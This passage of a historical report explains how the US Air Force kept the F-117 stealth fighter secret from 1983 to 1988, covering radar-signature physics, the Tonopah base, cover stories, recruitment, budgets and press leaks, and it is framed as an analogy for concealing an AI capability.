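# How the F-117 flew in secret from 1983 to 1988, and whether an AI capability could be hidden the same way

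## What was the F-117, and which facts about it were secret?

The Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk was a single-seat attack aircraft that the United States Air Force flew from the early 1980s until 2008. It was the first combat aircraft designed mainly to evade radar, at the expense of speed and agility. A unit of F-117s was ready for war in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not admit that the aircraft existed until 10 November 1988. Governments often hide weapons during development, but hiding one that pilots fly every week is harder. The F-117 is an unusually well-documented case of this, so this report uses it to consider whether a developer or a government could keep an AI capability in regular use without admitting it.

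The F-117 was a small night bomber, despite the "F" for fighter in its name. It was about 20 meters long and 13 meters across the wings, slightly larger than an F-15, one of the Air Force's standard fighters. It flew below the speed of sound and typically carried two 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs. It was meant to carry one pilot through the heavy defenses around a target and back.

### How radar finds an aircraft

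A radar transmits pulses of radio energy and picks up the echoes from objects in their path. The strength of an aircraft's echo depends on its radar cross-section, an area in square meters. *Radar Cross Section Lectures*, a course Fuhs taught to NASA engineers in 1982, defined it as the size of an imaginary object that scatters radio energy evenly in all directions and, if put in the aircraft's place, would return the same echo.

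An object's radar cross-section can differ greatly from its physical size. In one of Fuhs's examples, a flat plate 10 centimeters on a side faces a radar with a wavelength of 3.5 centimeters. The plate has an area of 0.01 square meters but a radar cross-section of about 1 square meter, the same as a sphere more than a meter wide. It acts as a mirror and sends the energy straight back in a narrow beam. When the plate is tilted, the beam misses the radar, which explains much of the F-117's odd shape.

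Distance matters even more than cross-section. A pulse spreads out as it travels, so the energy that reaches the aircraft falls with the square of the distance, and the echo thins out by the same factor again on its way back. The signal at the receiver is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the radar cross-section and R the distance. Every radar needs some minimum signal to register a target at all. The greatest distance at which it can detect one therefore grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section:

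R₂ / R₁ = (σ₂ / σ₁)^(1/4)

Fuhs calculated that a 40 percent cut in radar cross-section shortens the detection range by only about 10 percent. Even a 90 percent cut shortens it by just 44 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999). To shift the balance between bombers and air defenses, a designer has to eliminate almost the whole radar echo.

Suppose that a radar detects an ordinary aircraft, with a cross-section of 10 square meters, at 200 kilometers. Now cut the cross-section to 0.001 square meters, a factor of 10,000. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, and the detection range drops to 20 kilometers. If the aircraft is flying straight at the radar at 900 kilometers per hour, the defenders' warning shrinks from about 13 minutes to 80 seconds. The area that the radar covers shrinks to a hundredth of what it was, so stations whose coverage used to overlap may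 now have gaps between them that a pilot can fly through. (These are round numbers for illustration. The real ones were still restricted in 1999.)

An aircraft's radar cross-section, though, changes with the radar's frequency and the angle from which it looks at the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine explained in the same article that very low frequencies may often pick up a stealthy aircraft, and that the benefit comes from reducing the echo at the higher frequencies that missile batteries use to aim. Boyne wrote in a short profile of the F-117 that defenders could detect it but had extreme difficulty tracking it, which a missile crew needs to do.

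### How the F-117 shrank its echo

The most important measure was shape. Lockheed built the outside of the aircraft from flat panels, angled to send radar energy in directions where no receiver was likely to be. Flat panels make a poor wing, but Lockheed chose them largely because of the limits of 1970s computers. Its engineers predicted a design's radar echo with a program called Echo 1, which could calculate in only two dimensions, according to *Stealth*, a history by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. They could calculate the return from each flat panel and add up the results, but they could not yet do this for a curved surface. The underlying method came from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, who had published it openly. Designers of later stealth aircraft had faster computers and returned to curves.

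A coating on the panels absorbed part of the radar energy that struck it. The coating worked only if it was continuous, and every access panel interrupted it. In the early years, mechanics smoothed putty over the gaps by hand and let it cure for many hours before a mission. A former technician recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* (2001) that they called this "buttering."

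An aircraft's engines also make it easier to detect, because their spinning blades reflect radar strongly and their exhaust is hot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) describes how Lockheed buried the F-117's engines inside the fuselage behind screens with faceted crosspieces, which kept radar energy off the blades. The engines had no afterburners, and their exhaust mixed with cooler air and left through wide, flat slots above a ledge, so that only an observer above the aircraft could see into the nozzles.

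The rest of the F-117's stealth came from how the Air Force used it. Pilots flew the black aircraft at night and in radio silence, with the bombs inside the fuselage because bombs under the wings would have restored its radar echo. The autopilot did much of the flying, because the aircraft had to hold a precise attitude toward each radar along the route and pilots could not do this steadily enough by hand. Planners therefore had to know where the radars were, and without good intelligence about the other side's defenses, the F-117 was much less stealthy.

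### From study to squadron, 1974 to 1990

The F-117 program grew out of fear of Soviet air defenses. In the 1973 Middle East war, Israel flew some of the best American aircraft and lost more than 100 of them in 18 days. People in the Pentagon concluded that at that rate the Warsaw Pact would destroy NATO's air forces within weeks, according to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history of DARPA's projects. In 1974 DARPA began asking aircraft companies how small a radar signature would have to be to be useful, and whether they could build an aircraft with one that small.

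Secrecy nearly kept Lockheed, which later built the F-117, out of the competition. The company had reduced the radar echo of its spy planes for the CIA in the 1960s, but that work was so secret that DARPA's managers did not know of it and did not ask Lockheed to join their study. Lockheed had to get the CIA's permission to mention its own results, and then joined late, for one dollar by DARPA's account.

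In April 1976, Lockheed beat Northrop to the contract for two small demonstrator aircraft, code-named Have Blue. The better-supported date for their first flight is 1 December 1977. Ponder gives that date in *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*, an Air Force article, and adds that Bill Park flew the aircraft at Groom Lake, Nevada. Scofield, a retired Air Force general, gives the same date in his note *1 Dec 1977*. Van Atta and colleagues put the first flight 20 months after the contract award, which is also December 1977. However, Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study of when governments should reveal weapons, has the aircraft flying from April 1977.

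The two demonstrators made 36 and 52 flights. Both crashed, but by then they had flown against real Soviet radars and proved almost undetectable. The Air Force committed to a full-size weapon before the tests were over, and Lockheed received the development contract on 16 November 1978. The Pentagon skipped the usual prototype stage to save time. The first F-117 flew on 18 June 1981, 31 months after the contract.

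The 4450th Tactical Group, which flew the F-117, reached initial operational capability on 26 October 1983, according to a 1990 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. This meant it had enough aircraft and trained crews to go to war, in this case about ten aircraft. The first order was for 20, but members of Congress who knew of the program, including Senator Sam Nunn, pressed for more. Lockheed delivered the last of 59 in 1990. The whole program cost $6.56 billion.

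### What an unacknowledged program is

Most military secrets are details of things that are publicly known. A government might say that it has a certain submarine but not how deep it dives. In an unacknowledged program, or "black" program in Pentagon slang, even the existence of the thing is classified, and officials may not confirm it to outsiders. To learn about the program, a person needs a security clearance, a reason to know, and a formal briefing, which insiders call being "read in." For stealth, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees set up special subcommittees whose members could be told about it.

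The order to hide the F-117 came from William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. According to the participants' history on Pioneers of Stealth, he told the Air Force to design a fighter, "make the program black, and run it out of the Pentagon." He wanted the longest possible technical lead, according to Van Atta and colleagues, who interviewed him. The existence of a stealth research program was already public. Perry let that program continue as before and hid only the weapon, presumably because closing the program would itself have been a clue. In 1977 he predicted that the secret of stealth would be out within two years.

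The B-2 stealth bomber relied on the same basic idea as the F-117 in the same years, but the Pentagon discussed the B-2 in outline while refusing to admit that the F-117 existed. In October 1981 the Air Force announced that Northrop had won the contract to build a new bomber and named the main subcontractors. In 1986 it published the program's overall cost, though it still closely guarded the bomber's capabilities, and on 22 November 1988 it put the first aircraft on public display. Stealth technology therefore did not require an unacknowledged program, but Perry and his colleagues chose one for the F-117.

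### Four different secrets

"The secret of the F-117" can mean at least four things: that stealth works, that an operational stealth aircraft exists, how well the aircraft performs, or how to build one. These are easy to confuse, but what happened to each was very different.

By 1983, it was no longer a secret that stealth worked. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had announced the technology in August 1980 and claimed that it altered the military balance. The general physics was also public. Fuhs lectured on it in 1982, at NASA and then at the aircraft maker General Dynamics, and could refer his students to a commercial textbook from 1968.

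The program's unacknowledged status kept secret the fact that an operational aircraft existed. A secret of this kind is a single fact, so a clear photograph or a crash in the wrong place can reveal all of it at once. Brown's announcement had not revealed it, because a country that is developing a technology may be many years from having a squadron.

The F-117's performance was also secret, and in 1983 even the Air Force didn't fully know it. The Air Force had test measurements, but as Mahnken points out, nobody could be sure how effective stealth would be before the aircraft went into combat. An opposing air-defense officer could have used specific facts, such as the angles and radar frequencies at which the F-117 returned its strongest echo. Facts like these can stay secret long after the aircraft is public. In April 1990, well over a year after the acknowledgment, the Air Force showed two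 F-117s to a crowd at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Air & Space Forces Magazine's reporter was able to get measurements and a good description of the exhaust, but he had to infer that the aircraft carried no radar, and officials would not tell him what bombs it used.

How to build an F-117 was also secret in 1983, but a leak of this would have done the least damage, because there was so much to know. Such know-how is spread across design software, test ranges, coating recipes, manufacturing tolerances and the habits of a few thousand people. John Somerlot, a stealth specialist at Lockheed Martin, argued in a 2001 Air & Space Forces Magazine article that a sample of absorbent material gives a rival little, since the hard part is designing the material into an aircraft, producing that aircraft and keeping it working on an airfield. His employer built the F-117, so he had an interest in saying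 this. But his claim fits the experience of the early maintenance crews, who described applying the aircraft's coating as "more an art than a science."

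## How did the Air Force fly it for five years without admitting that it existed?

The Air Force hid the F-117 itself but left most of the operation around it in view, because much of it was too big to hide. By the end of the 1980s the unit had a 12,000-foot runway, about 2,500 military personnel and its own chartered airline service. The Air Force gave a dull explanation for what people could see, and where it had none, it relied on them not to ask.

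### The base at Tonopah

The Air Force kept the F-117s at the Tonopah Test Range, in the Nevada desert about 130 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The federal government had used this land for weapons work since 1940, when the Interior Department handed three million acres to the War Department for bombing and gunnery practice. From 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, ran tests there. There was very little on the site. As late as 1975 Sandia planned only two construction projects around Tonopah, to improve a 6,000-foot asphalt runway and to put up a workshop for heavy equipment, according to the 37th Fighter Wing's *History and Lineage of the F-117A Stealth Fighter Organizations* (1991). (The 37th took over the F-117s from the 4450th Tactical Group in 1989.)

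Construction began in October 1979. The first two phases were for another secret unit, the 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron, which flew covertly acquired Soviet-built MiG fighters so that American pilots could learn how to fight them. Those phases cost $7 million and $17 million and produced hangars, taxiways, a dining hall and a 10,000-foot runway. In March 1981 about 600 workers arrived to build $79 million of facilities for the F-117. They had completed half of the construction when the design was only 65 percent finished. Another $100 million of construction followed in fiscal years 1984 and 1985.

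The work at Tonopah for the F-117 overlapped with the work for the MiGs, and by the 37th Fighter Wing's account it looked like one continuous project for eighteen months. Anyone comparing satellite photographs would have seen a base growing steadily, with no obvious date when a new unit arrived. The wing's historians did not claim that anyone had planned the overlap. The MiGs may also have helped because a spy who learned that Tonopah held a secret could have found them and stopped looking.

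### The avionics testers

The Air Force formed the 4450th Tactical Group on 15 October 1979, twenty months before the F-117 first flew, and initially based it at Lake Mead Base, an isolated corner of Nellis Air Force Base near Las Vegas. Officially, the group tested avionics (aircraft electronics) on the A-7, a single-seat attack aircraft that the Air Force was retiring from its active units. The group's own recruits heard the same story. *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1993) reports that the officers and enlisted men who had joined by early 1981 believed they were preparing a unit to test A-7 weapon systems.

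The cover story held up well because much of it was true. The group did fly A-7s, and it needed them for training because the F-117 had no two-seat version and, at first, no simulator. The A-7's cockpit layout and avionics resembled those planned for the F-117, so new pilots spent about six months in the A-7, flying the kinds of routes they would later fly in the F-117. When the group could no longer handle all the training itself, it sent pilots to a National Guard unit in Tucson, Arizona, for basic A-7 instruction. The flying hours, the fuel and the mechanics' work were all real. Someone watching the flight line at Nellis in the summer of 1981 would have seen A-7s come and go, and the two off-limits house trailers that served as the group's headquarters.

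It's unclear how long the avionics tests remained the formal cover. The 37th Fighter Wing recorded that the A-7s operated "under the guise of an avionics test mission" until 15 October 1982, the night the first of the group's own pilots flew an F-117. It did not record what cover, if any, came next. The A-7s stayed until January 1989, two months after the Air Force acknowledged the F-117, and until then they were the only combat aircraft the group could let anyone see.

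Crews also used the A-7s as decoys for Soviet satellites. According to Warbirds Resource Group's *Vought A-7 Corsair II*, a hobbyist page that draws on Wikipedia, they deliberately left A-7s outside the hangars at Tonopah during the day so that the base would seem to hold nothing more exciting. Jalopnik's *Keeping Stealth Stealthy*, based largely on the memories of an F-117 technician, also describes the A-7s as the base's cover against satellites.

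The cover story's one weakness was that it didn't explain the security. Pilots at the Lake Mead Base could see how much the Air Force was spending on guards and classified communications for a small, remote building where people supposedly tested the electronics of an old attack aircraft. They kept their thoughts to themselves because their commander would not tolerate speculation, even within the group.

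If another story on the Warbirds Resource Group page is true, the F-117 unit later invented an explanation for the security too. In 1984 it sent some of its A-7s to an exercise in South Korea and deliberately let slip that they carried a secret atomic device that made aircraft invisible to radar. The "devices" were old napalm canisters, painted black, with a flashing red light and a slot labeled "Reactor Cooling Fill Port." Military police made the airfield's workers turn their backs as the aircraft taxied past. The false secret would have explained the guards and led curious people to investigate the wrong thing. But people often embellish stories like this when they retell them, so it deserves less trust than the official history.

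The group's paperwork also revealed little. Its flying squadrons were called "test squadrons," and most of its parts also went by a letter, such as S-Unit for the hospital and D-Unit for the weather forecasters. When Tactical Air Command created a support group in September 1981 to build and run the base, the stated purpose was to support "new activities programmed on the Northern Range Complex." For six of the group's units, including the hospital and the intelligence detachment, the wing's historians listed no activating order, the document that normally brings a unit into existence. This may have been a precaution or just poor filing. Either way, anyone searching Air Force orders would have found no trace of these six units.

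### Darkness, hangars and satellites

Until late 1988, every F-117 training flight from Tonopah took place at night. In the early years, crews often did not start work until an hour after sunset, according to a 1990 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. They launched the aircraft with the lights out. Brad Smith, an avionics technician who arrived in May 1988, told Jalopnik that he and his colleagues had only flashlights. They walked with a hand to the forehead to avoid hitting their heads on a black aircraft that reflected no light. New F-117s also arrived in the dark, inside a C-5, the Air Force's largest transport.

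Pilots flew beyond the closed range, and one crashed near Bakersfield, California, in July 1986. Over most of a route, only darkness hid the aircraft, by keeping people on the ground from making out its shape. Flying only at night burdened the Air Force less than it would have with most fighters, since the F-117 was a night bomber and its pilots had to practice in the dark anyway.

The aircraft stayed in hangars during the day. Tonopah eventually had 54 hangars for the F-117, enough for every aircraft. The Air Force had received 52 by the time it acknowledged the plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It’s Been Flying 5 Years*. This was expensive, but a satellite passing over at noon could photograph only A-7s and closed buildings.

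American officials had worried for decades about what a satellite could see in Nevada. Richelson (2013) published declassified documents about Groom Lake, the site some 70 miles from Tonopah where the CIA tested its spy planes. In 1961 the CIA's inspector general warned that the site was extremely vulnerable to unauthorized observation, including from the air. The next year a CIA officer proposed photographing it with an American reconnaissance satellite to learn what Soviet analysts might deduce from their own pictures. In the 1970s astronauts on the Skylab space station photographed the site by accident, and several agencies argued over whether to release the picture. Tonopah's planners could draw on this experience.

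The hangars were in plain view, however. A photo interpreter could have counted them, compared the total with the group's 20 or so A-7s, and concluded that the base held something else, but the roofs hid what it looked like.

### Recruiting people before telling them why

Alton Whitley, the first of the group's pilots to fly the F-117, joined without knowing that the plane existed. Air & Space Forces Magazine told his story in 1993. In the fall of 1980, he was a major teaching at the Fighter Weapons School at Nellis when he was told to report to a room in the visiting officers' quarters at a certain hour. Colonel Bob Jackson opened the door a few inches, asked for his identity card, shut the door, and after a while let him in.

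Jackson asked whether Whitley would put off the Army staff college, where he was due to go next, and stay at Nellis to fly A-7s. Whitley could not see why the Air Force would want to bring back the A-7, but Jackson made it clear that Whitley was not to ask questions. Whitley had to answer before he left the room, without talking to his wife. He said yes, which meant the family could keep its house in Las Vegas, his wife could keep her job, and he could keep flying.

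This method kept the secret from pilots who declined. A pilot who turned Jackson down would have learned only the cover story, that the Air Force was looking for people to fly an old aircraft.

Whitley worked on the A-7 program for a few months before anyone told him about the F-117. The group briefed its pilots one at a time, when a superior decided each was ready, and until then they felt they were on probation. By then Whitley had noticed that nearly all his new colleagues were combat veterans, and he had heard rumors of "stealth," which had come up in the 1980 presidential campaign. Then Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Fleming, the director of operations, showed him drawings of the F-117 and a photograph of a ground-test model.

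By 1988 the group was much larger and briefed its new members together. Smith told Jalopnik that he and others gathered in a secure room at Nellis, signed a stack of papers, and watched a film of the aircraft in flight. According to one paper, the penalty for revealing government secrets could be death. The briefing officer had them repeat the word "stealth" three times and told them never to say it again. They avoided it even among themselves at Tonopah, where they called the aircraft "the asset." After the government acknowledged the aircraft, the unit gave its members a press release to read to anyone who asked. Smith telephoned his father and could hardly say the word "stealth."

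Pilots who left the program had to sign papers that Air & Space Forces Magazine described as "essentially pledges to forget" what they had done there. Even after the Air Force acknowledged the plane, the group forbade pilots who stayed to say what they did for a living.

Very few people outside the group knew what it did. At Nellis, the group had told only one outsider, the two-star general who commanded the Fighter Weapons Center. Jackson reported outside the base's usual chain of command, to the director of operations at Tactical Air Command in Virginia.

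Even intelligence analysts with high clearances had to apply for more. In March 1984 the head of the CIA's scientific and weapons research office calculated that his agency needed 25 new clearances to study the implications of American stealth aircraft, according to a memo in Richelson's collection. A secret intelligence estimate from August 1985, on how the Soviet Union might react to stealth, included a diagram of a stealth aircraft marked Top Secret. The analysts had copied it from the magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology*, which had guessed the aircraft's appearance and was far off. Richelson took this as a sign that the Air Force may have kept its real data from the analysts, in which case some of the officials judging the Soviet response to the F-117 did not know what it looked like.

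### Commuting to a secret base

Most of the people who worked at Tonopah lived around Las Vegas and commuted by air once a week. The Air Force did not move families to the base. Passenger jets parked along the edge of the flight line at Nellis every Monday morning and Friday afternoon. The contractor, Key Air, flew Boeing 727s. In 1990, the commute involved 22,000 passenger trips a month on 300 flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is about 73 people per flight and about 2,500 people making the round trip each week, which matches the number of military personnel at the base.

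Flying personnel in was expensive, but housing their families nearby would have put thousands more people within earshot of jets that took off only at night. The Air Force also tried to make the base bearable. Early on, it bought used buildings from a California oil-drilling site for $1.5 million and shipped them to Tonopah. Later it built brick dormitories in a separate living area that everyone called the Man Camp, with a gymnasium, a bowling alley, a library and a pool. Smith remembered that the base served steak and lobster every Wednesday.

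The airlift had no convincing cover story. Every Monday, hundreds of people boarded flights with no announced destination, in view of the whole air base. Many of the people stationed at Nellis knew that the jets were taking workers to Tonopah, but they "didn't talk about it much," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Families kept quiet too. Whitley's wife, Ann, knew that he left early on Monday and came back on Friday afternoon, and that she must never ask where he had been. When she learned the rest from the television news on 10 November 1988, her husband was sitting beside her and could still only nod.

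The secret depended on two groups of people. A few thousand knew about the aircraft and had signed papers that threatened them with punishment if they disclosed it. A larger number had noticed something odd and didn't pursue it, though most of them had signed nothing. They were military families and people on a military base during the Cold War, and they were used to not asking questions.

### The money

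Less is public about how the Air Force hid the program's cost. The program appeared in classified budget documents under the code name Senior Trend, which did not reveal its purpose. It is unclear which lines of the published budget included the money.

The program's cost was at least small enough to hide. The $6.56 billion total from 1978 to 1990 averaged about $550 million a year, roughly a fifth of one percent of the more than $250 billion the Pentagon was spending annually by the mid-1980s. Nearly $2 billion of the total went to development and $4.27 billion to buying the aircraft. Construction, the part that a satellite could photograph, cost only $295 million.

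Borrowing parts probably helped too. The F-117 had a version of the F/A-18's engine, flight controls based on the F-16's, the B-52's navigation system, and the brakes of a Gulfstream business jet. Ben Rich, the head of Lockheed's secret projects division, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the company did this to save time and reduce technical risk. But a supplier also learns very little from an order for business-jet brakes, and has less reason to ask about the aircraft than if the order were for a new kind of brake.

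### Congress and Lockheed's missing documents

The Pentagon told only selected members of Congress about the aircraft, mainly through the special subcommittees of the two armed services committees. It did not confirm the aircraft's existence to anyone else.

In June 1986, Stars and Stripes (1986) reported on an inquiry by John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat from outside those committees who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its subcommittee on oversight and investigations. Dingell wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Lockheed's chairman, Lawrence Kitchen, that a Pentagon audit had found hundreds of secret documents, films and photographs missing from a major classified program at Lockheed's California division (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Congressional sources told reporters that the program was the stealth fighter, which the press called the "F-19."

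Dingell asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to investigate. It found that 1,460 classified documents were missing or improperly accounted for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Admits Security ‘Lapse’ on Secret Data* (1986). In testimony prepared for a hearing on 24 July 1986, Kitchen called the lapse "inexcusable" but said there was no evidence that any secret had got out. By March 1987, Dingell's count had risen to more than 1,500, according to his letter to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (U.S. House of Representatives, 1987).

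Some of the papers had been missing since 1983, and they reportedly included blueprints, photographs and films of the aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*. One employee had lost his job for taking stealth blueprints home to impress his girlfriend, who reported him to the company, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Pentagon holds back ‘stealth’ progress cash*. The Pentagon withheld a substantial part of its payments to Lockheed until the company improved its controls.

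Poor record-keeping does not prove theft. About 1,400 documents were unaccounted for, and Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, told Dingell's subcommittee that he had no information to suggest that they had reached an outsider. But he admitted that he could not rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing Stealth Data Believed Not in Soviet Hands*.

In *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation*, GAO reported that Lockheed's regular classified programs were in good order, but that its special access program, which required its own separate clearance, was badly managed. The Defense Investigative Service inspected the regular programs twice a year. In the special access program, among other failings, Lockheed did not take periodic inventories of its documents, as GAO recalled in a follow-up review. In August 1986, GAO sent Weinberger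 a report, *Need for DOD Inspections of Special Access Contracts* (1986), which mainly recommended that the Defense Department inspect these contracts.

Limiting the number of people who may know about a program also limits the number who can check on it. At Lockheed, the rules that kept the F-117's existence secret seem to have weakened the protection of its blueprints, because the ordinary inspectors were among the people kept away. (All but one of the missing documents were classified Secret, the middle of the three standard levels, so the loss may have been less grave than newspaper reports of "top secret" papers suggested.)

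Secrecy also made it hard for Lockheed's workers to discuss their jobs with anyone who might help them. In the last year of secrecy, a group of production workers sued the company over alleged health hazards from some of the aircraft's sensitive materials. The Los Angeles Times' *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing* listed the lawsuit among the things eroding the secret.

### The offer to Britain

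The Reagan administration also told at least one ally. The British prime minister's office kept a Top Secret file on "Project Moonflower," with 14 pages dated from 3 February to 9 December 1986. The British government released it on 30 December 2016, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence (Project Moonflower)* (2016). In *President Reagan letter to MT (briefing on Stealth technology)*, Reagan arranged for Margaret Thatcher to meet Weinberger and American experts. Her staff then prepared her for the meeting, and their papers included a letter from John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser.

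The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Project 'Moonflower'* summarizes a letter to Downing Street from the office of George Younger, the defence secretary. In it Britain declined an American offer to sell it "Stealth aircraft" for as long as "the programme itself remains strictly black." The summary does not name the F-117, but it is hard to see what else it could mean, since the only other large American stealth aircraft of the time was the B-2, which the Pentagon had already acknowledged.

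Britain's stated reason shows a limit of unacknowledged programs. An ally can keep a briefing secret, but to buy the aircraft it would have needed money, crews and its own secret airfield like Tonopah. Mahoney (2017), a historian of the Royal Air Force (RAF), suspected other reasons as well. The RAF attacked at low level in small groups and was already buying the Tornado for that purpose. Mahoney also thought it unlikely that the RAF would have bought more F-117s than the U.S. Air Force, which never had many. This was informed speculation, because he had not yet read the file.

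As Mahoney noted, several histories of the F-117 report that RAF test pilots evaluated it in 1986, while it was still secret. One of them, by Paul Crickmore, describes the invitation as thanks for British support of the American air raid on Libya that year. Mahoney thought the evaluation was probably part of Moonflower, but pointed out that these books cite no archival evidence for why it took place. The reported evaluation is plausible, since the United States was trying to sell the aircraft to Britain in 1986.

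The evidence that RAF exchange pilots served full tours in the American unit is solid only for the period after the Air Force acknowledged the plane in November 1988. Armed Forces Journal reported in November 1991 that two British pilots had flown the F-117 under an exchange program (reprinted in *Today in AFJ History*, 2013). One of them was Squadron Leader Chris Topham, who first flew it in April 1991. At the end of that year, the 37th Fighter Wing listed him as the head of a flight in one of its squadrons. An exchange pilot may have arrived before the acknowledgment, but neither source shows it.

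### A pilot's week

Whitley, Smith and Colonel Tony Tolin, who commanded the group from August 1988, described enough of the routine to reconstruct an F-117 pilot's week. Some details come from interviews Tolin gave in 1990, when the unit still kept much the same hours.

On Monday the pilot drives to Nellis without telling his family where he is going. He flies to Tonopah on a Key Air 727 with other pilots and mechanics. There he has a room to himself in the Man Camp, a 15-minute ride from the main base.

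On Monday night the pilot flies only once and finishes early, because nobody can be sure how well he slept over the weekend. He waits for darkness before he begins. He also checks which F-117 he is about to fly, because Lockheed kept improving the aircraft during production, so no two are quite the same. The ground crew sends him off by flashlight.

He sleeps through Tuesday morning in a locked dormitory with blacked-out windows. His commanders now know he has rested, so he can fly later into the night. The mechanics launch and recover two sets of flights on a typical night shift, and some of them go to bed after sunrise. Twelve-hour days are common. There is little to do at Tonopah besides work, though there is steak and lobster on Wednesday.

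Each month in 1990, a pilot flew the F-117 for only 15 to 20 hours and refueled in flight two or three times, usually in the dark.

On Friday he flies back to Nellis and drives home for the weekend. His wife does not ask him how his week was.

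## What reached the press before 1988, and how much of it was right?

The press began reporting on stealth before the F-117 existed. Aviation Week, a leading trade magazine, covered the Pentagon's stealth work in June 1975, ten months before Lockheed won the contract for its two demonstrators. Several publications later heard that an early Lockheed design had crashed in Nevada. According to Harris and Greenberger's *Shadowy Spending* (1985), a Wall Street Journal article on hidden military budgets, a local newspaper identified a Lockheed pilot who had been hospitalized. Reporters who followed up found that officials had classified the crash report.

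In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of Armed Forces Journal, wrote the most detailed early account of stealth, using unclassified sources. Perry asked him not to print it, and Schemmer agreed because he thought it might do "immense, grave damage" to national security.

### Brown's announcement of August 1980

Perry began to lose control of the story on 28 June 1980, when the Washington Post described a secret new bomber that radar could not detect. He and Admiral Daniel Murphy, the official responsible for protecting such secrets, decided to ignore the article and hope nobody followed it up, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981). In mid-August, Aviation Week and the Post ran items on a stealth bomber. On 20 August Perry briefed the House committee and told members that absolute secrecy was essential. That evening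 ABC News showed charts and drawings of the aircraft. One member complained that television viewers had got clearer information than the committee.

Brown held his press conference two days later. He confirmed that stealth worked, and Perry listed what would stay secret: the techniques, how well each one worked, and the characteristics, funding, and schedules of particular aircraft. Brown later called this a "firebreak," meant to stop the leaks before they reached technical details. But he told reporters it was "hard to believe that you can have things operational for very long" without something getting out, according to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980).

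Many people suspected that Brown also had a political reason for the announcement. President Carter had canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and was running for reelection against Ronald Reagan, who accused him of neglecting defense. A secret bomber that made the B-1 look obsolete could help Carter answer that charge. The House investigators, whose chairman came from Carter's party, concluded that the Pentagon had made the announcement to "look good in an election year." Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, testified that sources in the White House and the Pentagon had told him Carter ordered the first leaks to create an excuse for the announcement. Carter denied it in writing, and the investigators could not establish who was right.

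There was also a budget motive. Congress wanted a new bomber in service by 1987, and the candidates included modified versions of the B-1 and the FB-111, an older bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* reported widespread concern that the Pentagon was publicizing stealth to stop Congress from ordering a conventional design.

Brown's explanation deserves some weight. Annual spending on stealth had grown perhaps a hundredfold, so many more people knew about it, and Perry had warned him weeks earlier that the program's existence would soon leak. But on 18 August, four days before the press conference, Perry also telephoned Schemmer, offered him an update for publication and urged him to print it by the 21st. That does not fit well with trying to limit the damage from leaks. Brown and Perry most likely believed the secret was already lost and saw some advantage in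 announcing it before the election.

The public argument was about a bomber, which helped to hide the F-117. The exception was an article that Perry had encouraged, Schemmer's *US Has Been Flying Virtually Invisible Aircraft for Over Two Years*. It reported that several smaller, "tactical" stealth aircraft were in or near production, that none was operational yet, and that the Pentagon wanted them in service unusually early. This was close to the truth about the F-117, which first flew ten months later. But the number Schemmer got from a senior official, 300 to 400 stealth aircraft by 1990, was too high. Lockheed built 59 F-117s.

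When a reporter asked whether Lockheed's secret projects division was involved, Brown refused to name any contractor. He said a name would help people narrow their search to one or a few aircraft.

### The "F-19"

In 1981 Aviation Week identified Northrop as the builder of the stealth bomber. The company's stock rose 15 percent in a few days, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading until Northrop could explain the rise. The Air Force then reluctantly agreed to a public announcement of the B-2 program. Lockheed had more than twice Northrop's sales, and Harris and Greenberger suggested that it could therefore hide a secret aircraft in its accounts more easily.

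For the next few years, the press mentioned the fighter as a rumor in stories about the bomber. *Stealth Technology*, a newspaper article apparently from May 1983, mentioned "reports" that the Air Force was also developing a stealth fighter. By then the F-117 had been flying for almost two years, and it would be ready for war five months later.

In February 1985 an unclassified Pentagon budget document listed a program called Aurora, with $80 million for fiscal year 1986 and $2.3 billion for 1987. Officials refused to discuss it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Aurora Program May Involve Stealth Bomber or Fighter* (1985) reported speculation that it was either the stealth bomber or the stealth fighter. In hindsight, Aurora was unlikely to be the fighter, because $2.3 billion is more than half of what the Air Force spent buying F-117s over the entire program.

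Better information appeared that September. Harris and Greenberger reported that about 7,000 Lockheed employees in Burbank, California, were working on something the company would not discuss, and that C-5 transports were leaving the local airport late at night. Bill Sweetman, an aviation journalist writing a book on stealth, told them the fighters stood in individual hangars in a corner of the Nellis range and that people could see them flying at night.

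In May 1986 Sweetman (1986), in *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, an article for the Washington Post, wrote that there were at least 50 of the fighters and that they probably cost $40 million to $50 million each. The real purchase price averaged about $72 million, without development. Sweetman was candid about his methods. He said that he often had to repeat rumors that his Air Force sources would not confirm, and that he trusted them to warn him about false ones. (Soviet military publications often cited him anyway, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*.)

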